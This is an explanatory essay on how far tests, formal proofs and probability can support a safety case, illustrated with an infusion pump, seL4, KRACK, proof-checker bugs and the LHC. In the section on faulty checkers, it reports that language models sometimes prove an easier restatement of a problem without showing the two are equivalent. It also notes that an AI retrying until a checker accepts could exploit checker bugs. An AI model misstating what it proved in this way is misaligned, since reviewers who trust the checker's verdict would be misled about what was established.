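How much comfort to take from a search that found nothing depends on how likely it was to find something. Suppose the pump's maker thinks there is a 20% chance that the log is missing one particular kind of serious hazard, and asks a new team to look for it. The team finds nothing. Bayes' rule, which is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

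| Chance that the team would find the hazard if it existed | Chance that it exists, after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 0% | 20% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |

The first row describes the warfarin clinic's teams and any hazard outside their diagram. They could have met weekly for a year without learning of it. A second team with an independent 50% chance of success would reduce the 11% to about 6%, but one with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 11%. This is a good reason to vary the method, people and sources of information, as Potts and colleagues recommend.

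A period without accidents also doesn't show that a list of hazards is complete. Conlin and colleagues point out that because catastrophes are rare, not having had one doesn't prove that a site's precautions work. A hazard that kills someone once in 50 years on average would probably kill no one in the first ten.

The maker can measure part of a team's ability by giving it an old design with ten known hazards, without saying what they are. If the team finds nine, the maker has some grounds for using the 90% row for hazards of those kinds. It can't run the same test for a kind of hazard that nobody has yet thought of.

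## What a formal proof settles and what it leaves open

Engineers can sometimes account for everything a program might do, although nobody can list everything that might happen on a hospital ward. They use formal verification, a mathematical proof, usually checked by a computer, that a model of a system meets a written specification. A test covers one run of a program, whereas a proof can cover every run the model allows. If any part of a safety case can be finished for good, it is probably the formal proof.

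### A proof about the pump's controller

An engineer who wants to prove that the pump's controller never exceeds the set dose rate has four things to do.

1. She writes a model of the controller. Two whole numbers describe its state: *s* is the rate the nurse has set, and *r* is the rate the controller orders from the motor, both in millilitres an hour. At the start, *r* is 0. The controller updates *r* ten times a second and raises it by no more than 1 each time, so that the flow builds up smoothly.
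2. She writes a specification, the exact statement of what the controller must do. Hers is that after every update, *r* is no greater than *s*.
3. She looks for a proof. Her first update rule is "if *r* is less than *s*, add 1 to *r*". The proof breaks down, because when a nurse lowers the rate from 50 to 5, *r* stays at 50. The 2,000 bench infusions would have missed this if nobody lowered the rate during one. She changes the rule to "set *r* to *s* or *r* + 1, whichever is smaller". The result can't be greater than *s*, whatever the nurse did beforehand, and that completes the proof.
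4. She runs a proof checker, a program that confirms that every step follows the rules of logic.

The proof covers every sequence of settings in the model, and none can make *r* greater than *s* after an update. But the engineer made choices that the checker couldn't test. She wrote "after every update", so the motor may run at the old rate for up to a tenth of a second after a nurse lowers it. She set no minimum, so a controller that never starts the motor also meets her specification. And *r* is only a number in the controller's memory. If a nurse fits a wider syringe than the pump is set for, the patient gets too much of the drug even though the motor turns at exactly the ordered speed.

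Cliff Jones, who helped create one of the early methods for this kind of proof, said that people can at best prove that a program satisfies a formal specification. Whether the specification does anything useful "is an issue which is not susceptible to mathematical argument", he wrote in a passage that Bloomfield and Rushby quote. A proof is therefore complete relative to its specification and its trusted base, which is everything it relies on without proving, such as the hardware and the proof checker.

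Bloomfield and Rushby keep such proofs outside the safety argument and use the results as evidence. The case contains a claim like "this source code satisfies this specification", supported by the verification record and further claims about why the tools can be trusted. The pump's maker would also have to argue that the specification captures what the hospital needs and that the real pump behaves like the model. The inspector can question both claims as with any other claim.

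### The seL4 kernel

The best-known proof about working software concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that controls other programs' access to the processor and memory. In 2009 a team in Australia finished proving that seL4's C code behaves exactly as its specification describes. The proof rules out whole classes of common errors, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.

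The team has since proved some of what it had left open. The first two rows of this table show the two main additions, as described by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the work.

| What the team had not proved in 2009 | The position now |
|---|---|
| The compiler turns the C code into correct machine code. | Automatic tools prove this for some processors and settings. |
| The specification keeps programs from spying on or damaging one another. | The team has proved this for some configurations, apart from leaks through timing. |
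| The start-up code, about 1,200 lines, is correct. | The team still assumes this, although it proved an earlier version correct. |
| The hand-written assembly code, about 340 lines on ARM processors, is correct. | The team still assumes this, after reviewing the code by hand. |
| The hardware works as the model predicts. | The team still assumes this. |

*What the Proofs Assume*, by seL4's developers, explains the remaining assumptions. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and a faulty one could overwrite the kernel, so users must leave such devices out or verify the software that drives them. The proof that secrets don't leak covers only the channels in the model, and the developers know that the model omits some. For instance, an attacker might learn something from how long an operation takes.

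The developers say that someone could in principle prove most of these assumptions too, but that some about the physical world will always remain. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, for example, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. They also admit that, even within the proof, readers must trust the team to have found all the conditions that the kernel's own use of memory has to meet, because "our machine-checked proof doesn't force us to be complete at this point".

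The developers describe their list of assumptions as exhaustive. That claim is better supported than the same claim about a hazard log would be, because for most of the proof a checker rejects any step that depends on an unstated premise. But one listed assumption, that the hardware works correctly, assumes the absence of an unlimited number of physical faults. The team can show that it has listed this assumption but cannot list every way it might fail.

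Formal proof has made a large practical difference. According to seL4's developers, nobody has found a functional error in the kernel's roughly 10,000 lines of verified code since 2009, although people have tested and used it throughout. In the same period, they found small defects in every class of unverified code, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware. They also cite a test of CompCert, a C compiler with a similar proof, in which researchers used about six years of processor time to look for programs that it compiled wrongly. The researchers found no such errors in the current version, though they found them in every other compiler they tested.

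The seL4 team still runs hundreds of tests for every change to the code. According to Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, some tests cover code that the proof leaves out, some measure speed, and others run verified code to check whether the specification describes what the developers wanted. Jones said this last point can't be established mathematically.

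### The dispute over program proofs

Tony Hoare, a founder of program verification, wrote that programming is an exact science in that people can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of running it. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis replied in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was "bound to fail".

"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) bases its main argument on how mathematicians come to believe a theorem. Colleagues read the proof, retell it in their own terms, generalize the result and use it elsewhere, and in the process they find mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. The paper argues that proofs about programs are so long and dull that nobody would read them,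 and so nobody would have grounds to believe them.

De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives an automatic verifier a 300-line program and comes back to find a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". The programmer would know the program was formally correct, but not how far it was "reliable, dependable, trustworthy, safe". They added that the message would never appear for any real program.

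seL4 shows that prediction was wrong. The argument about reading is also much weaker now, because a person who trusts the checker doesn't need to follow every step of the proof. People still have to read the specification and study the checker, so both still need the social process that De Millo and colleagues described.

Their other arguments hold up better. People's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so no proof covers the step from one to the other. Real specifications can also be enormous. The French national railway's payroll involved more than 3,000 pay rates, and nobody believed that the specification of any large operating system was complete.

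They also pointed out that agreement between a program and its specification is good evidence only if people wrote the two independently. The pump's engineer could have kept her faulty first rule and changed the specification to "*r* is no greater than *s*, unless the nurse has lowered *s* since the infusion began". The checker would have accepted the proof, but the pump would still have given overdoses.

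De Millo and colleagues also warned that people who think a system can't fail tend to remove its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, made no special provision for run-time errors because they expected users to verify every program. A pump maker might drop a separate over-rate alarm because it had a proof about the controller. The patient would then have no protection against a fault in the motor.

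Leslie Lamport, a computer scientist who favoured verification, thought the paper made excellent observations but drew wrong conclusions from them. In a note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he complains that the paper offered readers a choice between sensible engineers who ignored verification and the most naive supporters of verification, of whom he admits there were many. In *A Polemical Overreach?*, Lipton (2019) recalled that an editor had chosen the paper for a book of 46 classics even though a valued colleague had objected to its polemics.

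The philosopher James Fetzer made a more sweeping objection in *Program verification* (1988). He argued that people can verify an algorithm, because it is a logical structure, but not a program, because it makes a physical machine do things. We know how physical machines behave only from experience, so he concluded that using proof to guarantee a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

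Peter Ladkin, a specialist in system safety, gives a very short refutation of the claim that programs cannot be verified in a mailing-list post, *Fetzer*. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If the specification is so weak that every program satisfies it, the proof takes one step, so verification is at least possible. Ladkin adds that a dependable system also needs a correct specification.

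In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, the logician Jon Barwise surveyed the angry correspondence that followed Fetzer's article. One group of critics said that the gap between a computer and its mathematical description becomes negligible at the level of individual logic circuits, and that anyone who disagrees must reject physics too. Two others blamed both sides. They said that the verifiers had oversold verification, and that Fetzer had treated evidence that a program is correct as if it were meant to explain why it is correct.

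Barwise thought that the verifiers had confused a model with the thing it represents, a mistake he called the "Fallacy of Identification". A theorem about the model is true of the computer only as far as the model fits, and there is usually no way to prove that it fits. But he pointed out that the same is true of all applied mathematics, and people often have good reasons to trust their models. The fit is often better for computers, because people built them and understand how they work.

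Fetzer was right that a proof about a program can't guarantee what a physical machine will do, but wrong to infer that there is little to gain from trying to prove programs correct. Paulson says Fetzer's argument is valid only against someone who wants to give up testing altogether. For the hospital, a controller with a proof is better than one without. But an author can't show by proof alone that nothing about the real pump remains to be examined, and she has no general theory to cover the rest. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, whose work Ladkin discusses, wrote that "we have no theory" of how models relate to the world.

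### The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi

WPA2 is the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks were using in 2017. In 2005 researchers had published proof sketches for the core of its "handshake", the exchange in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key. Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, notes that others had proved the encryption method secure, and that in more than a decade nobody had found an attack except guessing the password. Then he found one himself, which works like this:

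1. The device and the router exchange four messages. The device starts using the new key when the third one arrives.
2. The device encrypts each packet of data with the key and a counter, which goes up by one each time. The same counter value must never occur twice with the same key.
3. The attacker blocks the fourth message, in which the device confirms that it has the key. The router assumes that the third message got lost and sends it again.
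4. The device installs the same key a second time and resets the counter. New packets then reuse old counter values. If the attacker can guess what one packet contains, he can use it to decrypt another with the same value.

The attacker never learns the key, so the attack didn't contradict the theorem that the key stays secret. It worked because nobody had proved that the handshake and the encryption were secure together. The cryptographer Matthew Green asked in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) how the flaw had gone unnoticed for so many years despite the proofs.

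The flaw was in the WPA2 Wi-Fi standard itself, so any correct implementation was likely to be vulnerable, as Vanhoef warns on his website, KRACK Attacks. If a manufacturer had proved that its software followed the standard perfectly, it would also have proved that the software contained the flaw.

Vanhoef and his supervisor, Frank Piessens, proposed repairs, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 they found ways around both their own repairs and the adopted one. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and they had to include features that look irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving sleep mode. They also let the attacker in the model exploit a repeated counter value, which earlier models of this kind had usually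 ruled out by assuming perfect encryption. Their model reproduced the attacks when the repairs were left out, and they proved that those attacks and many others were impossible with certain repairs in place.

This is much better evidence than the informal arguments for the first repairs. But Cremers and colleagues knew to include repeated counters because Vanhoef had already exploited them, much as the pump's maker added allergies to its hazard log after patients had reacted.

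### Errors at the edges of verified systems

Some services run on several computers that must stay in agreement even when messages are lost, which is notoriously hard to program correctly. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three such systems that had machine-checked proofs and found 16 bugs (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017).

| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
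|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | The specification didn't guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once. |
| Verification tools | 3 | If a signal interrupted the verifier, it could approve an incorrect program. |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server expected each request to arrive in one piece and crashed when it received only part of one. |
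| The verified protocols | 0 | |

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months studying the verified systems and looked specifically for protocol errors. They found many such errors among the known bugs in mature systems without proofs. The 16 bugs in the verified systems were instead in interface code and specifications, which typically ran to only a few hundred lines. They wrote tests for those parts that detected 13 of the bugs.

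The three systems were research prototypes, and the study mostly left out operating systems and hardware, so the figures are a rough guide, but they agree with the record of seL4. More recently, a tester examined lean-zip, a compression library that its developers had proved correct, and found two bugs. One was in behaviour that the specification didn't cover, and the other was in the underlying software that runs such programs.

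If the maker has a machine-checked proof about the controller, someone reviewing the safety case can spend little time on the proof and most of their time on the specification and the code that reads the keypad and drives the motor.

### Faulty checkers and misstated theorems

Everything so far assumes that the checker is right. Schmalz (2012) asked on a mailing list whether differences in the reliability of proof checkers mattered in practice. Paulson, a creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, replied that he had never seen an error in a checker spoil a piece of work, but had seen many spoilt by unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties.

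In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI, and the widely used proof assistant Lean accepted it. Mathematicians have long suspected that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, the small core program that checks proofs.

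Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour after his report, according to a postmortem that skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Kumar's file also fooled Nanoda, a separate checker, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* recounts. It didn't have the same bug, but Kumar's demonstration also exploited an unrelated bug in Nanoda, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). Two checkers written by different people protect well against honest mistakes, because one mistake is unlikely to get past both, but less well against someone looking for a file that both will accept.

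Other flaws appeared within a few months of that one:

- In December 2025 the Isabelle developers released a version that failed to reject unfinished proofs when it built a project. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, announced a replacement in January.
- A week before the Lean developers fixed the Collatz bug, they fixed another that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean's notes describe it as a minor threat, because anyone able to exploit it already had easier ways to cheat.
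- The developers also fixed a bug that allowed a bogus proof which Nanoda accepted too. The notes from Lean give the developers' belief that a third checker was unaffected.
- Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean apparently approving a nonsensical proof of a famous theorem. The security firm found this flaw, which was in a function for handling text and not in the kernel, while using GPT-5.6 to review code.

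Most of these bugs would matter only if someone exploited them on purpose, and the developers usually fixed them quickly. An engineer who writes an honest proof about a pump has little reason to worry about them, but an AI system that keeps trying until a checker accepts something might come across one without anyone intending it. The maker would be wise to run several checkers on an AI-written proof, and to run them again when new versions come out.

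*Lean4Lean* (2024) describes one of the separate checkers, which is written in Lean itself. The checker's developers are also trying to prove that it is correct, but some program still has to check that proof.

A misstated theorem is harder to catch, because the checker is working properly. Derek Jones warns in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs* (2026) that language models sometimes rewrite a problem into an easier one and prove that, without showing that the two are equivalent. He gives no figures. For the pump, a model might prove that *r* never exceeds *s* as long as nobody changes *s* during an infusion, which is true even of the faulty first rule. Someone who reads only the checker's result would miss the added condition, so a person has to compare the theorem with the requirement.

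### What Gödel's and Rice's theorems imply

People sometimes cite two results in logic as reasons why no one could ever prove a system safe. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that if a consistent set of axioms covers basic arithmetic and a computer could list them, some statements about numbers can be neither proved nor refuted from them. He also showed that such axioms can't prove their own consistency.

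Neither result prevents the pump's engineer from proving that *r* never exceeds *s*, since she has already done so. Gödel's second result, however, affects the trusted base. The seL4 proof assumes that its underlying logic is consistent, and nobody could remove that assumption without relying on another system whose consistency is also open to question. This regress of reasons is real but harmless in practice, because, as seL4's developers remark, an inconsistency in the logic would create a much bigger problem for mathematics than the loss of one kernel's proof.

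Henry Rice proved in 1953 that if some programs' behaviour has a property and others' lacks it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has that property. So nobody can build a checker that passes every safe program and fails every unsafe one. But the theorem applies to methods meant to work on all programs, so an engineer can still prove something about one program, and she can write that program so that the proof is easy.

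A checker can also get round the theorem by sometimes answering "don't know". If the hospital accepts only controllers that come with a proof, it will turn away some safe ones, but it won't accept one that violates the specification. An AI agent that writes and runs programs could likewise run only those with a proof, though it would have to reject some safe programs to exclude all the unsafe ones.

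Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real device has. A controller with 40 bits of memory has about 1.1 trillion possible states, and a computer that examined a million of them a second would finish in 13 days. With 64 bytes of memory, there are about 10¹⁵⁴ states, and no computer could check them one by one. So for a single system, the obstacle is usually the number of states, and engineers look for arguments that cover many states together, as the one-line proof about the pump does.

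### Formal guarantees for AI systems

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, proposed extending proof from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. Their paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describes three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The proof may guarantee a limit on the probability of harm.

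Suppose an AI system chose the infusion rate for each patient. The engineer's model of the controller contained two numbers, but the world model for this system would have to describe how patients' bodies respond to the drug. The specification might require the chance of a toxic concentration in the blood to stay below one in a million. If the world model left out a rare liver condition, the guarantee would not cover patients who had it, even if the proof were flawless.

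Critics object that nobody can prove the world model accurate. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols but not about the world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. Barwise's comparison with the rest of applied mathematics is somewhat reassuring for a kernel, because engineers built the computer to behave like the model. It is less reassuring here because the model has to describe patients, who weren't designed to fit it.

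Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds only relative to the world model, but they argue that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can include a range of possibilities where scientists are unsure, and it can err on the side of caution. People can inspect it and test it against data. While the system is running, they can also watch for observations that don't fit the model, so that a simpler and safer controller can take over if any appear.

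This is a reasonable answer, but it changes what kind of safety case the proof belongs to. If people have to keep watching for signs that the model is wrong, the case is open-ended, with a proof inside it. The doubt about the model can also be far larger than the figure in the guarantee. The chance of harm is at most the chance of harm if the model is right plus the chance that it is wrong:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

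If the first term is one in a million and the second is one in a hundred, the hospital can be sure only that the risk is below about 1%. Reducing the first term to one in a billion would make almost no difference.

The question of who would write all the proofs is also a much weaker objection than it was in 2024. By September 2026 Anthropic's model Claude had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the subject of Trail of Bits' joke proof. An AI system could now plausibly write both the pump's controller and the proof about it. The maker wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because separate checkers could examine the proof and an engineer could read the one-line specification.

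Making proofs easier to produce helps less with the other two components. The theorem that Claude proved can be stated exactly in one line: for *n* greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. Mathematicians had agreed on what it meant for more than three centuries before anyone proved it. Doctors have no comparably exact statement of what it means for a drug to do a patient no harm, and they can't use a proof checker to find out whether a proposed one is right.

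## How much doubt remains in a finished safety case

Some doubt about the pump will remain even after its maker has tested it, proved a theorem about its controller and answered every objection anyone has raised. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) call this "the inevitability of uncertainty" in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The hospital would like to know how much doubt there is, and engineers have several ways to quantify it.

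### What testing alone can show

After 2,000 bench infusions without a failure, the chance that the next 2,000 will also succeed is only about even if nothing else is known about the system. This assumes that every failure rate was equally likely before the tests. The chance of *m* more successes after *n* successes is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is close to one half when *m* equals *n*. A hospital that gives 500 infusions a day would give the next 2,000 in four days.

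Aviation is much more demanding. Regulators want catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the lifetime of all aircraft of one type, which is 100 million to a billion flights. Bloomfield and Rushby convert this to about one failure in a billion hours. To establish even a 50% chance of a system lasting that long, testers would have to run it for a billion hours, or about 115,000 years, without a failure. With 1,000 copies on test, this would still take more than a century.

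### Confidence that there is no fault

Regulators do approve airliners, and the safety record suggests they are right to, so they must be relying on more than tests. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, propose that reviews, analyses and proofs give the regulator some confidence that the software has no serious fault at all. Let *p* be that confidence, and let *f* be the chance that the software fails each time it is used if it does have a fault. By the rule of total probability, the chance of surviving *n* uses is

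P(survive *n* uses) = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.9 and *f* is one in 10,000, the chance of surviving 1,000 uses is about 99%. After 100,000 uses the second term is almost zero, but the chance of survival is still 90%. Testing alone could never establish such a high chance of survival over so many uses.

Nobody knows *f*. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor therefore states only beliefs she can defend, such as *p*, and gives everything else the values that make the prediction worst. Suppose she is 90% confident that the pump has no fault, and it then completes its 2,000 infusions on the bench. The worst value of *f* for the next 2,000 is about one in 2,800, because a much higher rate would probably have shown up on the bench and a much lower one would probably do no harm during the next 2,000.

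| Further infusions without failure | Chance, knowing only the test results | Worst-case chance, if *p* was 0.9 before the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 97% |
| 20,000 | 9% | 93% |
| 200,000 | 1% | 90.5% |

These worst-case figures hold only if there have been no failures. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) explains that if *p* is the assessor's only stated belief, a single failure reduces the worst-case figure to zero, however many successes there were. The failure proves that there is a fault, and nothing she has said rules out a pump that fails nearly every time. Salako and Muhammad don't think this is too harsh, because it shows her how little she had committed herself to. To get a better figure, she needs evidence that even a faulty pump would rarely fail.

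The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that small departures from independence can matter a lot. If the technician used one batch of tubing throughout, the 2,000 infusions provide little evidence about other batches.

Everything then depends on *p*. Rushby interprets a value of 0.9 to mean that if assessors approved ten systems in the same way, at most one would ever have a critical failure. He supports high values for aircraft software by noting that no civil aircraft has had a catastrophic failure attributed to software approved at the most demanding level. The 737 MAX crashes don't contradict this record because the mistakes were in the requirements. The record therefore supports confidence only in the software. If makers of similar pumps had missed a serious hazard in eight cases out of 100, the hospital should not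 put *p* for the whole pump above 0.92, however good the code is.

### Approval in stages

A new airliner might make 1,000 test flights, far too few to support a prediction about a billion flights. Rushby and colleagues argue that the regulator doesn't need that prediction on the first day.

1. The regulator approves the aircraft on the strength of *p* and the test flights, which need to support only the first six months of service with a small fleet.
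2. If nothing goes wrong, those months become evidence, and the regulator can be confident about the next six months with a larger fleet.
3. The process repeats. If each stage covers ten times as many flights as all the experience before it, five stages take the fleet from 1,000 flights to more than 100 million.

If *p* is 0.9, the worst-case chance of a critical failure in each new stage is about 7%, which seems far too high for an airliner. If *p* is 0.99, it is about 0.7%. Staging reduces the testing needed before launch, but the first passengers' safety still depends heavily on the regulator's judgement of *p*.

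Rushby and colleagues say this is the first scientific explanation of how certification works in industries such as aviation. They offered it as a hypothesis and proposed asking certifiers whether it seemed plausible. If it is right, certification is partly open-ended even where the certificate looks final, because the evidence available at approval covers only the first stage and the case for continuing to fly depends on later reports.

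Developers of self-driving cars can use the same approach. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which the size of each deployment depends on a worst-case prediction for a limited period ahead.

Experience in one setting can also count towards another, up to a point. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), an assessor starts with 80% confidence in a vehicle. The vehicle then completes 200 scenarios without failure in a new setting, which has fewer adverse conditions than the old one. Her worst-case confidence is 84% if she ignores the old setting and 90% if she counts 1,000 failure-free scenarios there. Further experience in the old setting adds very little, because the remaining doubt is about other things, including whether the two settings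 are alike. The pump's maker couldn't use this result to justify moving the pump from an adult ward to a children's ward, where conditions may well be harder.

### Adding up doubts across an argument

The value of *p* is supposed to come from the safety case, so we might try to calculate it from the case's parts. Suppose the top claim depends on 20 pieces of evidence and assumptions, all of them necessary, and each is 99% likely to support what the author says it supports.

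Suppose a safety case depends on 20 claims, and its author is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, she can multiply these confidences to find the probability that all 20 are true, which is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If they might be related, she can add the 1% doubts instead. The total doubt can't exceed their sum, 20%, so the probability is at least 0.80. With 100 such claims, multiplying gives 0.37 and adding gives a minimum of zero, and many real cases have more than 100.

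Deleting part of the case also raises its score under both rules. If the author deletes half of it, the ten remaining items score 0.90 by either rule. Bloomfield and Rushby replied that unless the deleted half was redundant, the claim above it no longer follows, so the author has to repair the argument and reassess her confidence in it. That is a fair defence of the method as a whole, but the score itself doesn't show that the argument is broken. In August 2025 they added a note to their paper saying that they no longer recommend the two rules for general use.

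Other researchers have tried more elaborate calculations. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how claims depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Six used theories of evidence with separate scores for belief and uncertainty, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed the inputs to see whether the outputs still made sense.

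Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the 12 methods. Rushby and Bloomfield say in later papers that it was all 12, but Graydon and Holloway list no counterexample for the other three. One method combined confidence in a system's handling of two hazards with confidence that the hazard list was complete to calculate confidence that the system was safe. With 85% confidence in the list, the system scored 89.5%. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, the score fell only to 86.4%. A hospital using this method could get a reassuring score even if it were almost certain that the maker had missed a hazard.

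A single bad result shows that a method can produce untrustworthy numbers, but the method may still be useful. Graydon and Holloway also found that inventors usually supported their methods with a worked example, without a controlled experiment or historical study, and concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

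### The December 2025 method

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby replaced their old rules with several new ones. Which rule applies depends on why the subclaims support the claim above them.

- **Different evidence for the same claim.** If testing leaves 5% doubt and an independent analysis of the code leaves 10%, the two doubts are multiplied to give 0.5%. More evidence now raises confidence, which it never could under the old rules.
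- **Subclaims about separate risks.** The author takes a weighted average. Suppose overdose accounts for 60% of the concern about the pump, underdose for 30% and infection for 10%, and the maker is 90%, 95% and 80% confident in those branches. The result is 90.5%.
- **Subclaims that depend on one another in sequence.** If an alarm has to sound, a nurse has to hear it and she has to stop the pump, the author multiplies the chances, each calculated on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded.

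In every case, the author then multiplies the result by her confidence in the side-claim, the premise that the subclaims are enough. If the maker is 99% sure that the three branches cover every risk, its confidence in the pump falls from 90.5% to 89.6%.

The new method works well on Graydon and Holloway's example of the hazard list. With 90% confidence in the handling of the two hazards and 85% in the list, it gives 76.5% confidence in safety. If confidence in the list falls to 0.01%, confidence in safety falls to almost zero.

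Bloomfield and Rushby rely less on the formulas when they answer another group of counterexamples. Suppose 19 equally weighted branches score 99% and one scores 10%. The weighted average is about 95%, which hides a branch that is probably wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that reviewers would already have rejected the case, because reviewers calculate confidence only after judging every claim true. That works if the reviewers notice the bad branch. Deleting a branch can also still raise the average, as it does for the pump, which scores 91.7% without the infection branch. The total will rise unless a reviewer sees that the list of risks is no longer complete and lowers her confidence in the side-claim.

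The method is an improvement, mainly because it counts doubt about completeness in full, but the maker still has to decide how large that doubt should be. Bloomfield and Rushby present the method as a supplement to logical review, useful for comparing arguments and deciding where more evidence would help.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

The chance that an AI system's world model is wrong can be far larger than the risk calculated from that model, and the same is true of any calculated risk in a safety case. In the slides *Using Assurance Cases for a Go/No Go Decision*, Bloomfield (2024) recommends also asking "How wrong can I be?" Suppose the maker is 99% confident that the pump gives an overdose no more than once in a million infusions. If this is wrong, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. The expected rate could then be as high as about 11 in a million.

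*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this reasoning to global catastrophes. Suppose a report calculates the chance of a disaster as one in a billion, assuming its argument is sound. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of the disaster if it is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

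The chance that the report's argument is flawed is probably higher than one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite studies of hospital drug charts, which found the wrong dose in about 1–2% of administrations, even though the people calculating doses knew that lives depended on them.

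"Probing the Improbable" divides possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. The model may leave something out, as when the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected at most 8 megatons and got 15 because they had neglected a reaction involving lithium-7. Or the calculation may contain a mistake, such as the mix of imperial and metric units that destroyed a NASA spacecraft at Mars in 1999.

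### The safety argument for the Large Hadron Collider

Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's safety group answered in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) that cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider could produce, have been striking the Earth and the stars for billions of years without destroying them.

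The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano made the detailed argument about black holes, which has three parts. First, several physical theories predict that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, a black hole that didn't evaporate would have to be able to lose its electric charge quickly to be dangerous when made by the collider but harmless when made by cosmic rays, and that also seems unlikely. Third, even if both arguments failed, black holes that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars long ago.

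Neutron stars were the obvious candidates for the third layer, but *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that their magnetic fields could slow cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison. Many white dwarfs were unsuitable too, though Giddings and Mangano found eight with the right mass, age and magnetic field.

Ord and colleagues praise the layers but ask how sure anyone can be of the whole. They use deliberately simple figures:

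1. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive.
2. Suppose the most that society would accept is an expected loss of 1,000 lives. The chance of disaster must then be below about one in 6.5 million.
3. Suppose the chance that the safety argument is flawed is only one in 10,000.
4. The chance of disaster if it is flawed must then be below about 0.15%.

They say that nobody has given a good reason to think the real figure is lower than 0.15%, so the safety report should not be treated as final. They don't claim that the figure is higher.

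They also point to an earlier collider at Brookhaven in the United States. One analysis put the risk that it would turn the Earth into "strange matter" below two in a billion a year, using an argument of about 30 steps. A one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3%. The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed after the collider had been running for five years. It relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but that evidence is weak because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. Their correction lowered the estimated risk.

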